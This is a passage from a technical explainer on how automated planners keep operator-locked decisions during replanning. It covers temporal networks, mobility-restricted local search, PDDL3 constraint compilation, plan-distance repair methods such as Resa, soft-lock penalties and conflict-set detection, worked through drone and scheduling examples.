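Locking P at 10:40 cuts Q's range from 55 minutes to 15, even though the operator did not change Q. Locking Q restricts P in the same way.

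The last row fails because P takes 20 minutes and a 30-minute gap must follow, so Q has to start at least 50 minutes after P. Only 45 minutes separate 11:00 from Q's latest start at 11:45. The Bellman–Ford algorithm, which Bresina and colleagues used in MAPGEN, finds such failures by looking for a loop of constraints whose limits add up to less than zero. Here they add up to −5 because the plan is 5 minutes short. The algorithm's running time is a low-order polynomial in the size of the network, so it remains practical as plans grow.

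Every time in a calculated range belongs to at least one feasible schedule, but times from two ranges may not work together. P can start at 10:55 and Q can start at 10:50, but not in the same plan. The program therefore has to fix one time and recalculate the ranges before fixing the next. The same applies to an operator's locks. P at 10:40 and Q at 11:00 are each possible alone, but locking P at 10:40 rules out Q at 11:00.

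A simple temporal network cannot represent a choice between two orders. Suppose a third task, R, takes 30 minutes, can start at 10:00 or later and has to end by 11:10. R and P need the same camera, so they cannot overlap. If the solver has put P first, P has to start by 10:20 and end by 10:40 to leave time for R. The program will then reject a lock that starts P at 10:40, although that start would work if R ran first, from 10:00 to 10:30. Ten such pairs of tasks have up to 1,024 combinations of orders, and the calculation for one combination gives no information about the rest. A rejected lock may therefore mean only that the solver should try another order, as MAPGEN's super-move did.

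The network also does not account for power or data storage. In MAPGEN, a separate component calculated these by simulating the plan forwards from the start. A lock can satisfy every time constraint and still leave the rover with an empty battery, so the plan needs a resource check as well as a time check.

### Restricting moves in local search

Many solvers use local search, which starts with a complete plan and tries to improve it through small changes, called moves. *Local search*, part of the documentation for Timefold's scheduling software, gives the example of placing four queens on a four-by-four board so that none attacks another. The solver tries 12 moves, makes the best one and repeats, solving the puzzle after looking at 37 of the 256 possible arrangements. A component called an acceptor filters out moves that the search should not make.

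The program can apply a lock by refusing any move that would change the locked part. Human-Guided Search (HuGS), a set of tools from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, was built around this idea. *Human-guided search* (Klau, Lesh and colleagues, 2009) describes how the user assigns high, medium or low mobility to each element of the current plan, such as a customer on a delivery route. The search may make a move only if it operates on a high-mobility element and changes no low-mobility element. Such a move can displace a medium-mobility element, but the search cannot move a medium-mobility element directly.

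Low mobility keeps an element as it is in the current plan, so to lock drone A to site Y, the operator first has to put it there, which HuGS lets them do by hand. If each move swaps the sites of two drones, the program can then only swap B and C. It can still reach both feasible plans with A at Y, so in this small case the restriction does exactly what the operator wants.

In an example from the survey, seven elements start in the order 1 to 7, and a move swaps two neighbours. Element 3 has low mobility, 5 and 6 have medium mobility, and the others have high mobility. These mobility levels allow three of the six possible first moves: swapping 1 with 2, 4 with 5, or 6 with 7.

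Klau and colleagues give 12 as the number of orders the search can reach, but their rule allows 24. Nothing can pass element 3, so it divides the list in two. On its left, 1 and 2 can appear in either order. On its right, 5 and 6 cannot swap with each other, so 5 always comes before 6, and the last four places can have these orders:

| 4 before 7 | 7 before 4 |
|---|---|
| 4 5 6 7 | 7 4 5 6 |
| 4 5 7 6 | 7 5 4 6 |
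| 4 7 5 6 | 7 5 6 4 |
| 5 4 6 7 | 5 7 4 6 |
| 5 4 7 6 | 5 7 6 4 |
| 5 6 4 7 | 5 6 7 4 |

These 12 orders cover only the right-hand side. Each can be combined with either order of 1 and 2, which makes 2 × 12 = 24 orders in total. Without mobility settings, the search could reach all 7! = 5,040 orders.

Suppose the operator wanted only to keep 3 in third place and 5 before 6. The other six elements could then fill the remaining places in 6! = 720 ways, half of which have 5 before 6. The search can reach only 24 of these 360 acceptable orders. For example, the order 4 2 3 1 5 6 7 meets both requirements, but no series of allowed swaps leads to it, because 1 and 4 would have to pass through 3. If it were the best plan, the operator would never see it, and the software would give no sign that anything was missing.

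The result depends on the search's moves as well as on the mobility settings. If the search could swap any two elements instead of only neighbours, it could put 6 before 5 without swapping them with each other. For example, swapping 5 and 7 turns 5 6 7 into 7 6 5. The same mobility settings would then allow all 720 orders with 3 in place, including 360 that break the second requirement. To get exactly the 360 acceptable orders, the program could allow swaps between neighbours and between the two elements on either side of element 3, while still forbidding 5 and 6 to swap with each other. Developers who add a new kind of move should therefore check how it affects existing locks.

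HuGS also changes mobilities itself during tabu search. Simple local search can get stuck at a plan that no single move improves. Tabu search gets around this by accepting the best available move even if it makes the plan worse, and by temporarily forbidding moves that would undo recent changes. The HuGS version gives recently changed elements medium mobility for a set number of rounds, then restores the user's settings. The program therefore has to store the user's setting for each element separately from the temporary one, or it could lose the user's choices.

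### Stating locks as conditions on the whole plan

Some requirements concern the course of the mission instead of one variable, time or element. Planning researchers often write these in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. It describes each action by its preconditions, which must be true before the action, and its effects. A plan then produces a sequence of states, from the initial situation to the final one. Version 3 of the language, PDDL3, added constraints on that whole sequence. Mantenoglou, Bonassi and colleagues (2025), in *Two Constraint Compilation Methods for Lifted Planning*, define five of them, where φ and ψ stand for any conditions on a state:

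| Constraint | A plan satisfies it if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Always φ | φ holds in every state | Drone A is not over the village |
| Sometime φ | φ holds in at least one state | The team has a photograph of Y |
| At-most-once φ | φ holds during no more than one unbroken stretch | The access road is closed |
| Sometime-before φ, ψ | Whenever φ holds, ψ held in an earlier state | φ: the team has a photograph of Y; ψ: the marker is in place |
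| Sometime-after φ, ψ | Whenever φ holds, ψ holds then or later | φ: drone A has flown through dust; ψ: its lens is clean |

The last two constraints apply only if φ happens. A plan that never photographs Y satisfies the sometime-before constraint, because no photograph comes too early. An operator who wants both the order and the photograph has to add a sometime constraint.

#### Locking actions instead of states

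Constraints on states cannot always lock an action. Bonassi, Gerevini and Scala (2022), in *Planning with Qualitative Action-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL*, prove this with two plans that pass through the same states but begin with different actions. For example, if drone A can photograph Y with or without a polarising filter, and the model records only that a photograph exists, both actions lead to the same state. No condition on states can then require the filter.

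Their solution is to apply the constraints to the actions themselves. They also add two new kinds: one requires a certain action to follow another immediately, and one requires several actions to occur in a given order, with others allowed in between. A program called PAC-C then rewrites the planning problem so that an ordinary planner can solve it. This is called compiling the constraints away. For three common locks, it works like this:

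- If the plan must include an action, PAC-C adds a fact that only this action makes true, and makes that fact part of the goal.
- If one action must come before another, the earlier action makes a new fact true, and the later action gets this fact as a precondition.
- If the plan must never include an action, PAC-C deletes the action from the problem.

The rewritten problem has the same solutions as the original with its constraints, and the plans are no longer than before.

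The researchers tested PAC-C on 160 problems with the planner LAMA. LAMA solved 135 without constraints and 152 with them. But the researchers had written the constraints to help the planner find or improve plans, so an operator's locks might not have the same effect. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* that an added constraint can speed up a search by cutting off dead ends early, or slow it down by removing easy solutions.

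#### Compiling constraints on states

Conditions on states take more work to compile, because the program has to identify which actions could violate them. *On Planning with Qualitative State-Trajectory Constraints in PDDL3 by Compiling them Away* (Bonassi, Gerevini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method known as TCORE. For each action, it uses regression to calculate what must be true beforehand for the condition to hold afterwards. If drone A must never be over the village, TCORE adds a precondition that cannot be met to every flight that would take A there.

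TCORE needs a separate copy of each action for every combination of objects. With ten drones and 50 places, the single action "fly from one place to another" becomes 10 × 50 × 49 = 24,500 copies. Mantenoglou and colleagues avoid this with two newer compilers. LiftedTCORE does the regression on the general action and adds one precondition that rules out the combination of drone A and the village. The other compiler, LCC, adds "drone A is not over the village" to the preconditions of every action instead of using regression. The planner can still add the forbidden flight to a draft plan, but no action can follow it. Every finished plan must end with an artificial action that checks the final state in the same way.

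On 280 test problems, TCORE's rewritten versions contained about 21,000 actions on average, compared with seven for LiftedTCORE and eight for LCC. TCORE took around five seconds to produce them, while the newer compilers took less than a tenth of a second. LAMA solved 246 of the problems with LCC, 245 with TCORE and 238 with LiftedTCORE. The shorter versions made little difference because LAMA makes its own copies of the actions anyway. On an older set of problems with hundreds of constraints each, TCORE did best. The newer compilers therefore look most useful for a large fleet with few locks, especially as planners that work directly with general actions improve.

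All three methods produce hard locks. Mantenoglou and colleagues prove that their rewritten problems have the same solutions as the originals, apart from LCC's extra last action, so a correct planner cannot return a plan that breaks a constraint.

#### Temporal logic and state machines

Linear temporal logic allows more elaborate conditions, built from operators such as "next" and "until". Many planners turn such a formula into a state machine that tracks whether the plan obeys it. For the marker at site Y, the machine could have three states: no marker yet, marker in place, and lock broken. If the plan photographs Y before the marker is in place, the machine moves to "lock broken" and stays in that state. The planner combines this machine with its model of the mission and searches for a plan that avoids the broken state. Combining many machines can make the search much larger, which is why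 TCORE and its successors avoid them.

Guo, Andersson and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks*, use state machines to give a robot both hard and soft locks. Each step of a plan has this cost:

movement cost + hard-lock cost + β × soft-lock violation

The hard-lock cost is zero if a step is allowed and infinite if it is not. The weight β determines how much extra the robot will move to satisfy a soft lock. If the robot finds a blocked corridor, the program updates its map and searches again with the same formulas, so the operator does not have to re-enter the locks. Hard locks also apply when a person steers the robot by hand. As the robot approaches an area that would make a hard lock impossible to satisfy, the controller gradually reduces the effect of the person's steering to zero.

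Conditions of this kind let operators use knowledge that the model lacks. *Collaborative Human-Agent Planning for Resilience* (Singh, Miller and Reid, 2021) describes a study in which 24 people received reports about surveillance missions. The reports contained information that the planner's model could not represent, such as a warning of fog in certain map cells. The participants suggested workarounds, and the researchers translated these into PDDL3 preferences without changing the model's actions. The plans' expected return, a measure of how well they would turn out, rose by 10%.

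A person's request can become weaker when it is translated for the planning program. One participant wanted a drone to go to cell (4,3) and photograph a target. Singh and colleagues encoded this as a sometime-after preference: if the drone is in that cell, it has the photograph then or later. Under the definition above, a plan satisfies this preference if it never sends the drone there, or if it sends the drone there and then takes the photograph somewhere else, perhaps in the fog.

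PDDL3 constraints like those in the table deal with order but not clock time. Krarup and colleagues handle time windows in an older version of the language, PDDL2.1, by adding a fact that is true only during the window and making it a precondition of the action. To require the action as well, they add its completion to the goal.

### When a lock holds but its purpose is lost

Krarup and colleagues developed these methods to answer questions about plans, and their examples show how a planner can satisfy a request without giving the person what they wanted. Two warehouse robots, Tom and Jerry, must deliver two pallets. In the original plan, which takes about 20 minutes, Jerry delivers both. A user then asks that Jerry unload the second pallet only between minutes 11 and 13. The planner gives that delivery to Tom, who unloads the pallet after minute 19, and the plan now takes 23.5 minutes. This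 satisfies the request because it limits when Jerry may unload the pallet but doesn't require Jerry to unload it. When the researchers added that requirement, no feasible plan remained.

Requiring an action does not guarantee that it will be useful. When the user asked for Tom to set up shelf 4, the planner added the step, but nobody used the shelf. The researchers then required a chain of effects leading from the new action to one of the goals. The planner met this requirement by having Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and pick it up again before taking it to its destination, which lengthened the plan to 29 minutes.

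A more serious problem arises when a locked task depends on another task and the model omits the dependency. Suppose site Y lies behind a ridge, and drone A's pictures reach the base only if a fourth drone, D, hovers above the ridge and relays them. The operator has put this hover in the plan, but the model does not link it to the pictures. When the wind rises, the solver sends D to site Z in place of C, whose flight there would be slow.

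Drone A still photographs site Y, but no pictures arrive. The lock would count as kept under any of the four techniques because the drone's only permitted value is still Y, its start time has not changed, no move has altered its task, and the plan still includes the required action.

Tracing chains of effects would not reveal the problem, because it follows only effects that are in the model. It could even make the problem worse, because D's hover contributes to no goal in the model, so a program that removes unnecessary actions would remove it. When MAPGEN completed a plan, it added any supporting activities that the selected observations needed, but this worked only because the model contained the connections between them.

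The operator could lock D's hover for as long as A is taking photographs. This is quick, but it ties up D. The operator could instead require some drone to be above the ridge whenever A is photographing Y. That condition takes longer to write, but it would let C take over the relay if D ran low on battery.

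## Keeping the unlocked part close to the old plan

The solver can still change any part of the plan that isn't locked. In the drone example, the hard lock on drone A still lets the solver swap the sites of B and C. After the wind rises, the swapped plan takes 23 minutes, the same as the existing plan, so the solver may return it and make two drones change sites without saving any time. If drone C could reach site X in eight minutes instead of nine, the swapped plan would take 22 minutes and the solver would always return it.

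The operator could lock B and C too, but then the solver could not respond to the wind at all. Most operators want the software to be able to change the rest of the plan, but only for a good reason. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, note that radical changes after a trivial disruption confuse users. MAPGEN limited such changes by using a reference schedule to keep activities near their old times. A more general approach is to have the solver keep the number of differences between the old and new plans low.

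### Counting the differences

The usual count comes from Fox and colleagues. Plan distance is the number of actions that are in the old plan but not the new one, plus the number that are in the new plan but not the old one:

D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

Here π is the old plan and π′ the new one. Repeats count separately, so going from three battery changes to one adds two to the distance. In the drone example, each pairing of a drone with a site is one action:

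| Plan | Total after the wind | Distance from the existing plan |
|---|---|---|
| A-Y, B-X, C-Z (the existing plan) | 23 | 0 |
| A-Y, B-Z, C-X | 23 | 4 |
| A-X, B-Y, C-Z | 21 | 4 |
| A-Z, B-X, C-Y | 21 | 4 |
| A-X, B-Z, C-Y | 19 | 6 |
| A-Z, B-Y, C-X | 23 | 6 |

A drone that changes sites adds 2 to the distance, 1 for the pairing it loses and 1 for the pairing it gains. No plan has a distance of 2, because a drone can only move to a site that another drone gives up.

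The objective can include this count with a weight w, so that the solver minimises flight time plus w minutes for each difference. With the hard lock on A, any positive weight makes the solver choose the existing plan over the equally fast swap. If the swap took 22 minutes, a weight of more than 15 seconds would be enough to keep the existing plan.

Without the lock, the existing plan scores 23, the two 21-minute plans score 21 + 4w, and the fastest plan scores 19 + 6w. If the weight w is above 40 seconds, the solver changes nothing. If it is below 40 seconds, all three drones get new sites. No weight produces either 21-minute plan, although both look like natural compromises. The operator could get one of them by asking for the fastest plan with a distance of at most 4. But a limit on distance cannot replace a lock, because a change to A's assignment counts the same as any other, and both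 21-minute plans take A away from site Y.

#### What the count leaves out

Plan distance ignores order. If the old plan lays out a marker and then photographs site Y, and the new plan does the same two things in reverse order, the distance is zero. Patrón and Birch (2009), in *Plan proximity*, account for order by finding the longest series of actions that appears in both plans in the same order. They count the actions outside that series and divide by the combined length of the plans. For the plans A B C D and Y A C Z, the shared series is A C. That leaves four actions out of eight, a difference of 0.5. Reversing a plan of two actions also gives 0.5.

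Their full measure also compares the situations in which the two plans end:

proximity = 1 − α × plan difference − (1 − α) × outcome difference

The outcome difference is the share of facts about the world that differ at the end of the old and new plans. The weight α is 0.5 by default. If the model includes whether a photograph has a scale in it, swapping the marker and the photograph lowers the score twice, once for the order and once for the result.

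Goldman and colleagues use a different measure, based on how well a compression program can shrink the two plans together. Similar plans share long stretches of text, so they compress well. Unlike a count of identical actions, this measure distinguishes small changes in wording from large ones. In the count, flights to Y at 60 metres and at 70 metres are as different as flights to two separate sites.

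### Repairing a plan or starting again

A solver can also stay close to the old plan by starting its search from that plan. Fox and colleagues built such a method on the LPG planner and compared it with replanning from scratch. Their method kept more of the old plan and took less computation.

Their method could handle only changes that happened between the end of planning and the start of the mission. Goldman and colleagues extended it to disturbances during a mission and tested it alongside a repair method of their own. Across more than 700 planning and repair problems in three domains, repair again took less computation than replanning and changed less of the plan. They did not test changes of goal, partly because they had no good way to measure the size of such a change.

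Starting from the old plan does not guarantee that the new plan will be as close to it as possible. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* (Saetti and Scala, 2022) introduced the first method that does, called Resa (short for "repair for stability"). Like the compilers in the previous section, Resa rewrites the planning problem so that an ordinary planner can solve it.

#### How Resa charges for changes

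In the rewritten problem, the cost of an action depends on its relation to the old plan:

| Action | Cost |
|---|---|
| An action from the old plan, up to the number of times it appears there | 0 |
| An action that is not in the old plan | 1 |
| A further repeat of an action from the old plan | 1 |
| Dropping a step of the old plan | 1 |

To penalize the solver for leaving out steps of the old plan, Resa adds a fact dᵢ for each step i, meaning that the solver has accounted for the step, and makes all these facts part of the goal. Carrying out the step makes dᵢ true at no cost. A dummy "drop" action (Saetti and Scala call it "give-up") also makes dᵢ true, but it costs 1 and has no other effect. The solver first completes the real plan. It then takes a "switch" action, which rules out any further real actions, and a drop action for each step it left out. The total cost equals the plan distance,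 so the lowest-cost solution is the plan closest to the old one.

Saetti and Scala illustrate this with an agent that has to reach a key on a grid. Its old plan goes from (4,0) to (3,0), up to (3,2), left to (0,2) and up to the key at (0,3), seven moves in all. After the first move, the agent finds a wall in its way. It could reach the key in six moves by going left along the bottom row and up the left side, or in eight by going back to (4,0), walking round the wall to (3,2) and following the old plan from there.

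| | Left along the bottom | Round the wall |
|---|---|---|
| Moves to reach the key | 6 | 8 |
| New moves (cost 1 each) | 5 | 4 |
| Moves kept from the old plan (cost 0) | 1 | 4 |
| Old moves dropped (cost 1 each) | 6 | 3 |
| Plan distance | 11 | 7 |

Resa chooses the route round the wall, although it is two moves longer, because it minimises only plan distance. An operator who also cares about speed would have to add the number of moves to the objective.

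Both distances in the example also count the move from (4,0) to (3,0) as dropped, although the agent has already made it. The solver can avoid this by repeating the move. Suppose the agent goes back to (4,0), forward to (3,0), back to (4,0) again and then round the wall. This plan adds five moves and drops two, so its distance is still 7 and Resa treats it the same as the eight-move plan, even though two of its ten moves are pointless. Deleting completed steps from the old plan before comparing solves the problem. The distances then become 10 for the bottom route, 6 for the eight-move route round the wall and 8 for the ten-move one.

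#### Tests of Resa

For their 2025 tests, Saetti and Scala took problems from the 2018 International Planning Competition and disturbed each one by carrying out one, two or five random actions at the start. The old plan for each problem was the shortest any competitor had found. Each run was limited to 30 minutes.

Repair kept far more of the old plan than replanning from scratch did. With the planner Delfi1, which guarantees the best solution, the average distance from the old plan in a domain called Spider was 10.4 with Resa and 37.5 with replanning. In another domain, Caldera, Resa's average was zero, so the old actions still solved every problem. Replanning made about four unnecessary changes there on average.

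Finding the closest plan was not always harder than finding the lowest-cost one. After one random action, Delfi1 solved 83 of 106 problems with Resa and 82 from scratch; after five, it solved 71 and 79. Saetti and Scala suggest that the old actions become less relevant as the situation moves further from the one they were planned for.

A simpler planner, A* search without a heuristic, seemed to benefit much more from Resa in 2022, when it solved 189 of 318 problems with Resa and 118 by replanning from scratch. In 2025 it solved 193 with Resa and 181 from scratch. Nearly all of the change came from better results for replanning from scratch, so the earlier advantage was probably due in large part to how the comparison was set up.

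Saetti and Scala also compared Resa with LPG-adapt, the repair program that grew out of the work of Fox and colleagues. LPG-adapt could not run four of the seven domains because they contain effects that occur only under certain conditions. In the other three, with Delfi1 solving the rewritten problems, the results were:

| Domain | Solved by LPG-adapt | Solved with Resa | Average distance, LPG-adapt | Average distance, Resa |
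|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agricola | 16 | 13 | 110.0 | 18.0 |
| Data-Network | 48 | 48 | 4.94 | 1.85 |
| Termes | 54 | 37 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

LPG-adapt solved more problems, but Resa found plans closer to the old ones. In Agricola the difference in distance is large enough to matter to anyone who has to check the new plan. In Termes it is negligible, so LPG-adapt would be the better choice.

Resa's guarantee also depends on the planner that solves the rewritten problem. LAMA, which looks for good plans without proving that they are the best, can handle larger problems. On the larger Termes problems, its repaired plans had an average distance of 1,028 from the old ones, compared with 683 when it replanned from scratch. The old plans for these problems were very long, and Saetti and Scala think they gave the search little useful guidance. A tool advertised as making minimal changes should therefore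 show whether its solver can prove that they are minimal.

#### Adding a hard lock to Resa

Deleting the drop action for step i lets Resa enforce a hard lock on that step as well. The goal still requires dᵢ, which only the drop action or the step itself could make true, so every plan that reaches the goal must now include the step. The deletion rules out only plans that omit the step, because a plan that includes it does not need the drop action.

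When the old plan repeats an action, Resa counts the occurrences in order, so the solver cannot match the second before the first. If the old plan includes two photographs of site Y, deleting the drop action for the second photograph locks both. Deleting only the drop action for the first means the new plan must include at least one photograph of Y.

Raising the cost of a step's drop action puts a soft lock on that step. If the cost is 5, the solver keeps the step as long as doing so adds fewer than five differences elsewhere in the plan. One rewritten problem can therefore combine hard locks, soft locks, and a mild preference for keeping the rest of the old plan.

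These locks control only whether a step happens. The solver may still move the step to another point in the plan, so fixing the order requires one of the constraints from the previous section. Locking a completed step would be a mistake, because the solver would have to repeat it. In the grid example, locking the first move would force the agent to make the pointless trip. Locking the second move, which the wall blocks, would make any plan impossible.

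### What counts as a repair

Mission planners often think in tasks that take several actions. Photographing a site, for example, might consist of calibrating the camera, flying there, taking the picture and sending it back. Hierarchical task network (HTN) planning software uses standard procedures to break each task into smaller ones until only actions remain. If something goes wrong, the software can redo the affected task and leave the others unchanged.

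*HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* examines three repair methods of this kind: SHOPFixer, which Goldman and colleagues developed, IPyHOPPER, and one by Höller and colleagues that the comparison calls Rewrite. All three keep the actions that the vehicle has already carried out. They differ in what they accept as a repair:

| Method | Condition for a valid repair |
|---|---|
| Rewrite | The standard procedures could have produced the whole plan from the start, including the completed actions |
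| SHOPFixer | Every remaining action can go ahead, and every remaining procedure meets its own starting conditions |
| IPyHOPPER | Every remaining action can go ahead |

Suppose one procedure for a task consists of actions a, b and c, and another consists of a′, b′ and c′. If c becomes impossible after b, SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER would try the second procedure, which gives the plan a, b, a′, b′, c′. Rewrite would reject this plan because no procedure produces that sequence.

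This happened in the satellite tests. In one case, an instrument lost its calibration after the satellite had calibrated it and pointed it at its target. In the procedures, an observation always follows a calibration, so no plan built from them can contain two calibrations in a row. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER still recalibrated the instrument, while Rewrite proved that no repair existed under its definition.

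IPyHOPPER's looser condition can keep a procedure in the plan when it is no longer allowed to start. This can happen if a procedure may start only while a safety officer is on site, the model attaches this rule to the procedure instead of its actions, and the officer leaves before a later use of the procedure. SHOPFixer would detect the problem because it records which earlier action made each required fact true and which later task needs it. If a disturbance makes the fact false, SHOPFixer starts replanning one level above the first task that needed it.

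The researchers gave each method the same 3,500 repair problems, each with one disturbance and a limit of 300 seconds. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER repaired every satellite plan. Rewrite repaired between 60% and 85%, depending on the problem, counting all the plans that needed no repair. With planetary rovers, SHOPFixer repaired every case of the last and largest problem, while IPyHOPPER repaired 36%. Most of IPyHOPPER's failures across the rover problems were timeouts. In the third domain, which schedules factory orders, Rewrite solved every problem. The researchers had added an action to this domain that resets an order, so the procedures could produce a plan that recovers from a failure.

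The choice of method matters to an operator who has not locked anything. SHOPFixer and IPyHOPPER try to change as little of the task hierarchy as possible. Rewrite keeps the completed actions but does not try to preserve the rest. All three count as "plan repair", so an operator cannot tell from the name alone how much of the plan will survive.

### Keeping commitments instead of actions

Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues argue in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning* that a new plan should keep the commitments the old one created, which may be a better goal than similarity. In their example, a traveller plans to fly from Phoenix to Los Angeles with a long stopover in Las Vegas. A friend who lives in Las Vegas hears about the plan and arranges to meet the traveller at the airport. If a cheaper fare then appears, the traveller should still be free to change flights as long as the new ones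 allow the meeting, because the commitment is only to the meeting.

Minimising plan distance can lead to the wrong plan. Suppose a traveller is due to fly to Las Vegas in the morning, meet a friend there in the afternoon, and fly on to Los Angeles in the evening. Replacing the evening flight with one at noon gives a distance of 2, but the traveller misses the friend. Taking a bus to the Las Vegas airport and another to Los Angeles that evening allows the meeting to go ahead, but gives a distance of 4.

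Talamadupula and colleagues represent a commitment as a condition that the plan should bring about, such as the traveller being at the airport at three o'clock. Each condition is a soft goal, with a reward for meeting it, a penalty for missing it, or both. The solver looks for the plan with the greatest net benefit. Similarity to the old plan can be represented in the same way, as a commitment to its actions, so a developer can combine both kinds of commitment and choose the weight of each.

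The weights have to be chosen carefully, as the experiments by Talamadupula and colleagues show. They awarded 500 points for reaching an ordinary goal and deducted 1,000 for missing it, a difference of 1,500. They also deducted 1,000 for each action dropped from the old plan. Leaving action costs aside, a solver using these values would give up an ordinary goal rather than drop two old actions. The researchers acknowledge that their results depend on these values.

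Their planner also handled large numbers of soft goals poorly. They designed an experiment to compare similarity with commitments but had only begun collecting results, so the case for commitments rests on their argument and examples like the Las Vegas trip.

The argument is convincing when someone has stated the commitment. If the operator knows that a ground team is waiting at site Y with spare batteries for drone A, a lock on that assignment protects it better than a general preference for small changes. But many commitments never reach the planning software. The friend in Las Vegas might make arrangements without telling the traveller. Keeping the new plan similar to the old one gives these commitments some protection and reduces the work of checking the new plan. It therefore makes sense to lock the decisions known to matter and use plan distance for the rest.

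### What a penalty can promise

Both approaches put a price on breaking something, as a soft lock does. In the three-drone example, a penalty of three minutes kept A at site Y before the wind but not after it, because the price of the lock rose from two minutes to four. The table shows how this price depends on C's flight time to site Z:

| C's flight to Z | Best plan with A at Y | Best plan with A elsewhere | Price of the lock | Soft lock with a penalty of 3 |
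|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17 | 15 | 2 | Holds |
| 10 | 21 | 19 | 2 | Holds |
| 11 | 22 | 19 | 3 | Tie |
| 12 | 23 | 19 | 4 | Broken |
| 20 | 23 | 19 | 4 | Broken |

The lock breaks once the flight takes more than 11 minutes, although neither A nor site Y has changed. The operator would have had to foresee this when choosing the penalty. However strong the wind on that one route, keeping the lock never adds more than four minutes, because C can always go to site X instead. A five-minute penalty would therefore preserve the lock through any delay there, but not through every other change. If A's own flight to Y took ten minutes instead of six while C's still took six, keeping the lock would add six minutes and the solver would break it.

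Other soft locks also affect the outcome. Suppose that, after the wind, the operator adds a second soft lock to keep B at site X, again with a penalty of three minutes. The 19-minute plan now breaks both locks and scores 25. The best alternative that breaks only the first lock scores 21 + 3 = 24. The existing plan again has the lowest score, 23, so A stays at Y because of a lock on B. If the operator later releases B, the solver will move A as well, which an operator who looked at each lock separately would not expect.

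If the solver finds the best plan, it will break a soft lock only when this improves the objective by at least the penalty. This isn't guaranteed with a solver that returns only a good plan, because it may miss the plan that keeps the lock. With either solver, a soft lock never makes a mission infeasible. If drone A breaks down, the solver adds the three-minute penalty to the plan's score and sends another drone to Y.

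A finite penalty cannot guarantee that a decision will stand, and the objective may not measure what the operator loses if the solver changes it. The operator sent A to site Y because the other cameras cannot cope with the glare. With a three-minute penalty, the solver will give up good photographs of Y to save more than three minutes of flying. If the mission needs those photographs, the operator should use a hard lock, even though some changes will then leave no feasible plan.

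## When a lock cannot be kept

A hard lock sometimes leaves no feasible plan. In the timing example, P lasts 20 minutes, Q lasts 15, and Q must start at least 30 minutes after P ends. With P locked to start at 10:40, Q can run from 11:30 to 11:45 at the earliest, which met its original deadline of 12:00. Suppose another mission now needs the antenna that receives Q's data, so Q's deadline moves to 11:40. Q would then finish five minutes late, and every way to finish sooner changes something that a person decided or that the model treats as fixed.

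### The conflict set and the possible repairs

A conflict set is a smallest group of constraints and locks that cannot all hold together. If you drop any one member, the others can hold, although a different conflict set in the same plan may have fewer members. The one here has five, and a five-minute change to any of them repairs the plan:

| Member of the conflict set | Smallest repair | Who might have to agree |
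|---|---|---|
| P starts at 10:40 (the lock) | Start P at 10:35 | The operator who set the lock |
| P lasts 20 minutes | Cut P to 15 minutes | The scientists who need P's data |
| Q starts at least 30 minutes after P ends | Cut the gap to 25 minutes | The engineer who asked for the gap |
| Q lasts 15 minutes | Cut Q to 10 minutes | The scientists who need Q's data |
| Q ends by 11:40 | Extend the deadline to 11:45 | The other mission |

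The model also has a rule that P cannot start before 10:00, but this rule is not in the conflict set because dropping it would not resolve the conflict. The operator can also combine smaller changes, for example by starting P two minutes early and cutting the gap to 27 minutes.

Locking P to an exact start time sets two limits, "no earlier than 10:40" and "no later than 10:40", and only the first is part of the conflict. The operator could release that limit and keep the other. The solver could then start P at any time from 10:00 to 10:35, so the operator might add a new limit, such as "no earlier than 10:30", to keep P close to its old time.

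A plan can have several conflict sets at once. Suppose the airspace that P needs also closes at 10:50. P's lock and duration now conflict with the closure. Starting P at 10:35 would meet Q's deadline, but P would end at 10:55, after the airspace closes. Starting P at 10:30 would resolve both conflicts.

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) distinguish conflict sets from minimal correction sets. A minimal correction set is a group of goals whose removal makes the problem solvable, with no goal removed unnecessarily. It has to include at least one member of every conflict set. If both durations are fixed, there are three corrections here: release the lock, drop the closure and the gap, or drop the closure and the deadline. An operator who cannot reopen the airspace therefore has to release the lock. Larger problems may have far too many conflict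 sets and corrections to display. A test problem that Fouilhé and colleagues built with 19 goals had 224 conflict sets and 313 corrections.

### Finding a conflict set

If all the constraints concern times, the program can read the conflict set from the loop that the Bellman–Ford algorithm finds. In the example, the loop consists of these five limits, in minutes:

- 10:00 − P's start ≤ −40
- P's start − P's end ≤ −20
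- P's end − Q's start ≤ −30
- Q's start − Q's end ≤ −15
- Q's end − 10:00 ≤ 100

Adding the constraints cancels every term on the left and leaves −5 on the right, so the plan would need 0 ≤ −5. If a loop passes through each time only once, its constraints form a conflict set, because removing any one of them breaks the loop.

Constraints on fuel, power or the assignment of drones can involve many variables at once, so a loop of time differences is not enough. In linear programming, where the constraints are linear equations and inequalities, a conflict set is called an irreducible infeasible subsystem. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, describe two basic ways to find one:

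- The deletion filter starts with all the constraints and removes them one at a time. If the rest are still infeasible, the constraint stays out. If they become feasible, it goes back in.
- The additive method starts with nothing and adds constraints until they become infeasible. The last one added must belong to a conflict set, so the program keeps it and repeats the process to find the others.

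The same methods work for integer programs, but each check takes longer. In *Why Not?*, Khan (2026) used deletion to explain why a scheduler for Earth-observation satellites had rejected certain images. Each explanation took about 0.2 seconds with 25 requested images and 11.3 seconds with 200. Explaining every rejection in the 200-image case took 14 minutes.

#### QuickXplain on the example

Junker (2004), in *QUICKXPLAIN*, introduced a method that usually needs fewer checks on long lists of constraints. It repeatedly divides the list in half and tests whether one half contributes to the conflict. The program can treat some constraints as given, such as the durations of P and Q. The other four go into a list, here in the order earliest start, gap, deadline, lock. QuickXplain then makes these checks, each of which includes the two durations:

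| Check | Constraints included | Feasible? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four | No | There is a conflict |
| 2 | None of the four | Yes | The durations alone do not cause it |
| 3 | Earliest start, gap | Yes | The deadline or the lock is needed |
| 4 | Earliest start, gap, deadline | Yes | The lock is needed |
| 5 | Earliest start, gap, lock | Yes | The deadline is needed |
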